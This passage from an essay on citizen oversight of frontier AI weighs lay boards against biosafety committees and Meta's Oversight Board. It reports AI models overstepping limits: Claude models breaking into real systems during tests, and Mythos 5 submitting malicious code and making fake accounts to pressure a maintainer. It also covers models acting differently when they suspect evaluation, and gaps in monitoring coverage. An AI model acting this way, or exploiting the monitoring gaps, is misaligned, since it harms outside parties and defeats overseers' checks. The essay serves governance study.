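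Specialists can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's private data and agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A lay board could not settle that dispute, but it could reasonably insist on a threshold that outsiders can check. A warning threshold is of little use if people who have seen the evidence can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

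Containment for an AI model also has two parts. Anthropic protects the model's weights from theft, runs risky work in "sandboxes" (isolated computing environments) and uses software that blocks some actions. These measures are roughly like the walls and airlocks of a P3 laboratory. Training the model to behave well is more like weakening a bacterium so that it does little harm if it escapes, though trials predict a model's behavior less reliably than a bacterium's.

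Some containment failures are simple. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the models were online. A board member without technical training could ask who checked that the connection was off.

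The accident with Mythos 5 happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. For a hacking exercise, AISI deliberately gave the model internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. A lay board could have asked beforehand why a hacking exercise needed the open internet, although AISI presumably had an answer that satisfied its own specialists.

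Outsiders could probably help most with accident procedures. One of the four break-ins took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) but left out the relevant set. Staff came across that set while gathering material for METR. A board would want to know whether the company would have found the January case if no outsider had asked for documents.

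Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, so using Claude was reasonable, but it meant that one of the company's models was checking the conduct of others. A board could ask independent experts to read a random sample of the transcripts Claude had cleared. If they read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95 per cent confident that Claude had missed fewer than 1 in 1,000. That would still allow for as many as 9,200 missed cases among the 9.2 million, so checking by hand would catch a careless search but could not rule out a rare disaster.

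### Evidence kept from the public

Monitoring looks like the easiest of the four tasks for a layperson, because the basic facts are easy to understand. Roughly half of the text that Anthropic's models handle as agents within the company eventually reaches one of its main monitors. Software filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. Anyone can ask about the half that doesn't reach those monitors, or whether reading 50 cases a week is enough.

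But Anthropic left specific weaknesses in the system out of the public version. It wanted, with good reason, to keep them out of search engines and later models' training data, because those models might learn from them how to avoid detection.

Three METR researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's report and published their assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

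A lay board that read only the public version, however carefully, would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Even good questions might not have helped, because members would not have known which examples to ask about. The Cambridge board could not compel answers either, but it had local critics who knew what went on in such laboratories.

METR's own access depended on Anthropic's consent. The company could have vetoed the October review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), in the middle of that month Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and gave up any veto over their published risk analysis. It kept the right to remove confidential information. METR next studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent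 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the public METR's conclusions, but disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A lay board should demand at least that much from any evaluator. The board would also need someone working for it who has read the private version and is allowed to say publicly when a deletion hides something that matters to the conclusion. Some doubt would remain, because METR and Anthropic researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the confidential evidence.

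A lay board is also well placed to decide what standard of proof a model should meet. The October reviewers called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although their best guess was that the risk was low. A board that applied the Cambridge standard, beyond all reasonable doubt, would probably have refused permission, while one content with the most likely answer would have granted it. The choice depends on how much doubt people will accept in return for the model's benefits, and specialists have no special authority over that.

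Lay members could also understand why METR's reassurance would not last. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot yet do much harm, that is little evidence that a more capable successor will be safe, so any approval on those grounds should expire when the next model arrives.

### Tests that the model recognises

Mythos 5.2, a later version of the model, shows the limits of testing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model can consider this without acting on it. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a definite choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company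 barely estimated how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of real situations but always behaves well when it treats a situation as a test, which it does in a fraction *a* of tests. Testers will then see misbehaviour at a rate of

*r* × (1 − *a*)

If the true rate is 1 in 100 and *a* is 43 per cent, testers see about 1 case in 175, which is somewhat misleading. If *a* is 96 per cent, they see 1 in 2,500, and a common fault looks rare. Neither published percentage measures *a*, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The calculation shows how large the error could be, but nobody yet knows how large it is.

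A test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in re-creations of the July accident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, which may have made it more willing to attack. But its reasons for thinking so were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that telling it the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nobody real is involved. A lay board could likewise refuse to accept "it thought it was only a test" as an excuse.

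Boston's inspectors visit laboratories without warning so that staff can't prepare. It is much harder to surprise an AI model that suspects a test nearly every time it is given one. A board should therefore give less weight to clean test results and more to records of what the model does in ordinary use.

Those records also have problems. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The records are also confidential, and METR's experience suggests that the public part can give too favourable a picture. As a board becomes less able to rely on a developer's tests, it needs more of the evidence that the developer is least willing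 to publish.

### Meta's Oversight Board

A board with access to a company's secrets may come to depend on the company. The best-known outside board funded by the company it judges is Meta's Oversight Board. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and also develops AI models, created the Board to hear appeals about posts it had removed or left up. Meta pays for the Board through a trust, so it cannot simply stop a member's salary after an unwelcome ruling. The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. Its members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, so the Board can help show whether such a body stays independent, but not how well ordinary citizens would judge.

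The Board has criticised Meta repeatedly. In September 2026 Meta announced a trial in parts of Latin America of Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said publicly that the notes were not enough to replace professional fact-checking and urged Meta to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). In October the Oversight Board (2026) called for more consistent and transparent enforcement in a statement about Meta's handling of an Instagram account called "No Kings" and of elections in Brazil, as IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reported.

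Members of a company-funded board can evidently criticize the company in public, which is more independence than many institutional biosafety committees have shown. But the Board was responding to what Meta had already done or announced, and its advice left Meta free to continue the trial. The release of a dangerous model would also be much harder to reverse than a bad rule about posts once people had copied the weights.

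Meta also decided at the start which kinds of case the Board could hear. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* lists five choices for an AI company that wants such a body: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and its resources. A company that makes all five choices alone can keep awkward questions off the agenda without pressuring any member. For example, it could bar the board from asking whether to release a model at all, which would make the members' right to speak freely less valuable.

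### Three possible designs

A lay board for frontier AI could belong to a city, sit inside a company or an evaluator such as METR, or represent a country. The table assumes that a city board has the powers cities have now and that a national panel has its own scientists and engineers.

| Test | City board | Lay seats on a company's or evaluator's committee | National citizens' panel with its own experts |
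|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Poor: it can inspect buildings, but learns little about the models | Potentially the best, though members may have to keep most of it secret | Good if a law gives its experts access, otherwise poor |
| Competence | Depends on whether the city pays for advisers and can find independent ones | Members hear specialists regularly but may defer to them | Probably the best, because the experts answer to the panel |
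| Authority | Strong over data centres, weak or barred over models | Usually a minority vote | None unless a law gives its decisions effect |
| Independence | Free of the company, but the city may want its taxes | Weak if the company appoints members, better with an independent evaluator | Selection by lot helps, but someone still chooses the experts and witnesses |
| Durability | Possible with paid staff | Lasts while the company or evaluator wants it | Needs a permanent budget, since members would serve for short periods |

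A city board could do useful work on a data centre's noise and water use, but it has too little access to frontier AI models and too little power over them to deal with catastrophic risk.

Lay seats would be the quickest reform, because a company could create them without waiting for a legislature. Experience with biosafety committees suggests that two outsiders among many specialists would rarely change a vote, but might get a clearer explanation. An evaluator's committee seems a better place for them than a company's. METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, and lay members could press it on how much doubt is acceptable and whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. But the evaluator has access only with the developer's permission, and its staff may come to see problems as the company does if they work inside it for long enough.

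A national panel fits the risk better, because people across the country could suffer from a dangerous release. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched with help from Connected by Data, goes further and wants citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity, help set the pace of AI development, and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

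That would protect the assembly from a government that favours its own country's companies, but would also leave it with no obvious way to obtain a developer's confidential records or enforce a decision. For now only governments can compel a company to open its files, so a panel will probably have to depend partly on one to pass the tests of information and authority.

No panel of any kind could choose members, hear both sides and reach a sensible verdict in the twelve days between GPT-5.6's preview and its approval. A national panel could instead spend several months deciding in advance how much doubt to accept, what a company must disclose and which findings should stop a release. Its experts would then apply those rules to each new model and refer back to the panel any case the rules did not settle.

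This division of labour gives the staff a great deal of power, and paid staff already do much of the checking in Boston and Cambridge. A panel of citizens who serve for six months could easily end up approving whatever its permanent experts recommend. It would need the right to call critics of its staff to testify, and the staff would need to publish their internal disagreements so that members could see where the experts were unsure.
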